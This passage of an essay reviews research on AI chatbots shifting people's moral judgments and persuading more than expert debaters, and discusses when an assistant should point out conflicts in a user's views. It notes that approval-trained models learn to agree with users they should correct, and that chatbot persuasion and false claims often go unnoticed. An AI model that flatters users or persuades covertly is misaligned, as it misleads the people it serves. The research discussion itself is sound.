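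| Chatbot's aim | Participants | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More lenient | 47 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Stricter | 26 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| None (neutral topic) | 47 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

Some of the chatbot's points were presumably good, and some of the first ratings may have been too harsh or too lenient. But the chatbot chose which way to argue based on a number, not because it had found a mistake. A change of mind after such a conversation therefore does not by itself show that anything was corrected. Participants also found the two chatbots about equally convincing, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that the influence went unnoticed.

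The design has a weakness, because the first rating determined which way the chatbot pushed. Someone whose opinion of an act hovers around 6 may happen to answer 8 one day, and will probably give a lower number next time whatever anyone says to them. This regression to the mean shifts ratings in the same direction as the chatbot. The table's results for neutral conversations do not rule it out, because they combine high first ratings, which would tend to fall, with low ones, which would tend to rise.

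Teng and colleagues therefore split the neutral ratings at 5. Straight after the conversation, neither half had changed significantly, but the ratings the chatbot had argued about had. This is good evidence of an immediate effect, although people who have just chatted about pets may simply repeat their first rating, while people who have discussed the act may judge it afresh.

The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. Over the next two weeks, the high ratings from the neutral conversations fell as well, as regression to the mean would predict. Teng and colleagues compared the groups' changes from just after the conversation to the follow-up, but comparing changes from before the conversation to the follow-up would have been more informative. Some of the change in the last column may therefore not be due to the chatbot.

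Another study from the same month avoided this problem by choosing the direction at random. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, one that reasoned from rules that people must not break and one that reasoned from whatever produces the most well-being overall. In the first of two experiments, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone, discussed them with one of the two versions a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that. Lyu and colleagues used the answers to estimate separately how strongly each person was inclined to follow rules and to maximize well-being.

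The two groups had started out alike. After the discussions, people who had talked to the rule-based version were more inclined to follow rules, and people who had talked to the other version were more inclined to maximize well-being. In each group, the other inclination did not change significantly. The difference between the groups was smaller two weeks later but still clear. Regression to the mean cannot explain it, because people were randomly assigned to the two versions.

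Each version argued from a recognized moral theory and moved people towards it. Like Ana's two idealized selves, similar people ended up further apart because different systems had helped them think about the same dilemmas. The results do not show that either group was reasoning badly, or which group, if either, had improved.

An assistant may itself apply a single theory inconsistently. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum tested this in *Incoherent by Design?* (August 2026) by asking models several versions of a moral question from the standpoint of one theory. With help from another AI model and human annotators, they translated the answers into formal logic and looked for contradictory pairs. The rate of contradiction ranged from almost zero to 78 percent, depending on the theory and the scenario.

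The three models tested were small, open ones, far weaker than the leading assistants of late 2026, so the figure is weak evidence about those assistants. Some of the questions also differed slightly in the moral tension they raised, which could justify different answers. Even so, the finding matters for the difference between telling and arguing. An assistant with inconsistent views can still be right that Ana's three views conflict, because the conflict does not depend on who points it out. But it would be a poor guide to resolving the conflict, since it might recommend giving the money one day and keeping it the next.

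### How much an assistant can say

AI systems can now change people's minds more effectively than skilled human persuaders, at least in text. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. In most of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The AI models shifted opinions 4.6 points more than debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for them.

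The models seem to have been more persuasive largely because they wrote more. They wrote about 294 words per reply in under a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held a model to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37, and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness, compared with 75 percent for the number of accurate claims.

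Hackenburg and colleagues mention three ways that making more claims could increase persuasion. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the point that matters to a particular listener, or people might treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Finding the point that matters to someone is part of helping them deliberate, but being impressed by the length of a list is a bias that an idealization of their informed preferences should remove.

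The data do not show which explanation is right, but other results from the experiments are not encouraging. People were hardly more likely to suspect a persuader of making things up when more of its claims were false, and they felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

One of the experiments comes close to Ana's situation. People talked to an AI model or a professional fundraiser and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the model gave about 15 pence more on average. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. In the experiments on policy, the models' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. We might expect a person who had discovered what they really wanted to go on wanting it, though people also forget facts they would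 be glad to remember.

The difficulty remains even when an assistant's claims are accurate. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a chatbot that persuaded people even though about 96 percent of its claims met the study's standard of accuracy. The chatbot was less persuasive when people were told that its aim was to persuade them. Their response was sensible, because someone who knows that a speaker has taken a side has reason to wonder which facts the speaker left out.

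### Asking instead of arguing

An assistant can also help people to work out what they think without having a conclusion in mind. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system that does this in order to teach an AI model one person's values. In their main study, 21 people watched a simulated farm worker pick apples and clear rubbish near other workers' orchards, and explained what would make its behaviour respectful. The system worked in four steps:

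1. The person commented on several contrasting examples of the worker's behaviour.
2. A language model guessed which features the person was using, such as whether the worker stayed in its own orchard, and suggested others they might consider.
3. The person said which features mattered and why, and could go back and change their earlier comments.
4. The system asked about the example it was least sure how to classify, and then used the whole conversation to judge new ones.

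With the reflective conversation, the assistant predicted people's later judgments with 68 percent accuracy, compared with 59 percent for a version without it. This score gives equal weight to respectful and disrespectful cases. In a second study, nine people judged dilemmas about self-driving cars, and the figures were 65 and 53 percent. But a simple neural network trained on 30 of each person's judgments reached 79 percent on those dilemmas, so a conversation is not always the best way to learn what someone values.

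Several people changed their idea of respect after the system suggested a feature they had not thought of. Blair and colleagues see this as a benefit of reflection, and it may well be. But the system was tested on judgments people made after talking to it. If a suggestion gave someone a new standard, which they then applied, the system would have predicted their judgments better without having found a standard they already held. Researchers could check for this by giving people different suggestions at random and seeing whether their standards diverge, as they did in Lyu and colleagues' experiment.

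The same method would suit Leo and Ana better than an argument. An assistant could ask Ana about the idle bystanders at the pond and about finding a drowning child there every morning. The first case counts against keeping her savings and the second counts in favour, so asking about both at least avoids steering her towards one way of resolving the inconsistency.

### When to speak and when to hold back

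An assistant should mention a conflict mainly because the user would probably want to know about it. Many people in the lottery experiments changed their choices once they saw that they had broken a rule they wanted to follow. An assistant that plans Ana's month by the sea without comment also helps her act on a view she might give up if she thought about it. Kazeev and Phan cite evidence that models trained on people's approval learn to agree with users they should correct, so the assistant's silence may come more from its training than from respect for Ana.

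A critic can reply that almost everyone's views conflict somewhere, so an assistant has to choose which conflicts to raise. Suppose it mentioned the drowning child whenever someone planned a holiday, but never mentioned the person's need for rest when they planned a donation. It would push many people toward donating without saying anything false or making an invalid argument. The critic is right about this danger, but the assistant can address it without staying silent. It could follow a rule of mentioning a conflict only if it bears on the request, and apply that rule whichever way the user seems likely to resolve the conflict.

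The case for restraint rests on how many people an assistant talks to and how persuasive it can be. A friend who presses Ana to give affects one person's savings, whereas a widely used assistant could press millions of people to resolve the same inconsistency in the same way. It can also produce arguments faster than anyone can examine them. Ana also asked for a spending plan, not moral advice.

These are strong reasons for an assistant not to argue for a repair unless asked, and even stronger reasons for it not to act on a prediction. They are much weaker reasons against telling Ana about the conflict, which takes two or three sentences. An assistant that kept to a human length could do harm, since the coached debaters still moved opinions by almost ten points. But a short message gives her time to think of an objection before she reads the next argument.

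If Ana asks which repair the assistant favours, it has less reason to hold back, and refusing could seem evasive. It can give its opinion, say that her own views do not settle the matter, and make the best case for the other two repairs. It should also tell her if it is trying to persuade her.

Suppose Ana hears all this and still wants her month by the sea. By Yudkowsky's rule for human helpers, the assistant should then plan it. She has told the assistant what to do with this money, but she may not yet have decided which of her three views to give up. So the assistant doesn't have to pretend that her views now fit together, and it shouldn't record that she has decided distance matters and use that to answer for her the next time she has $5,000 to spare.
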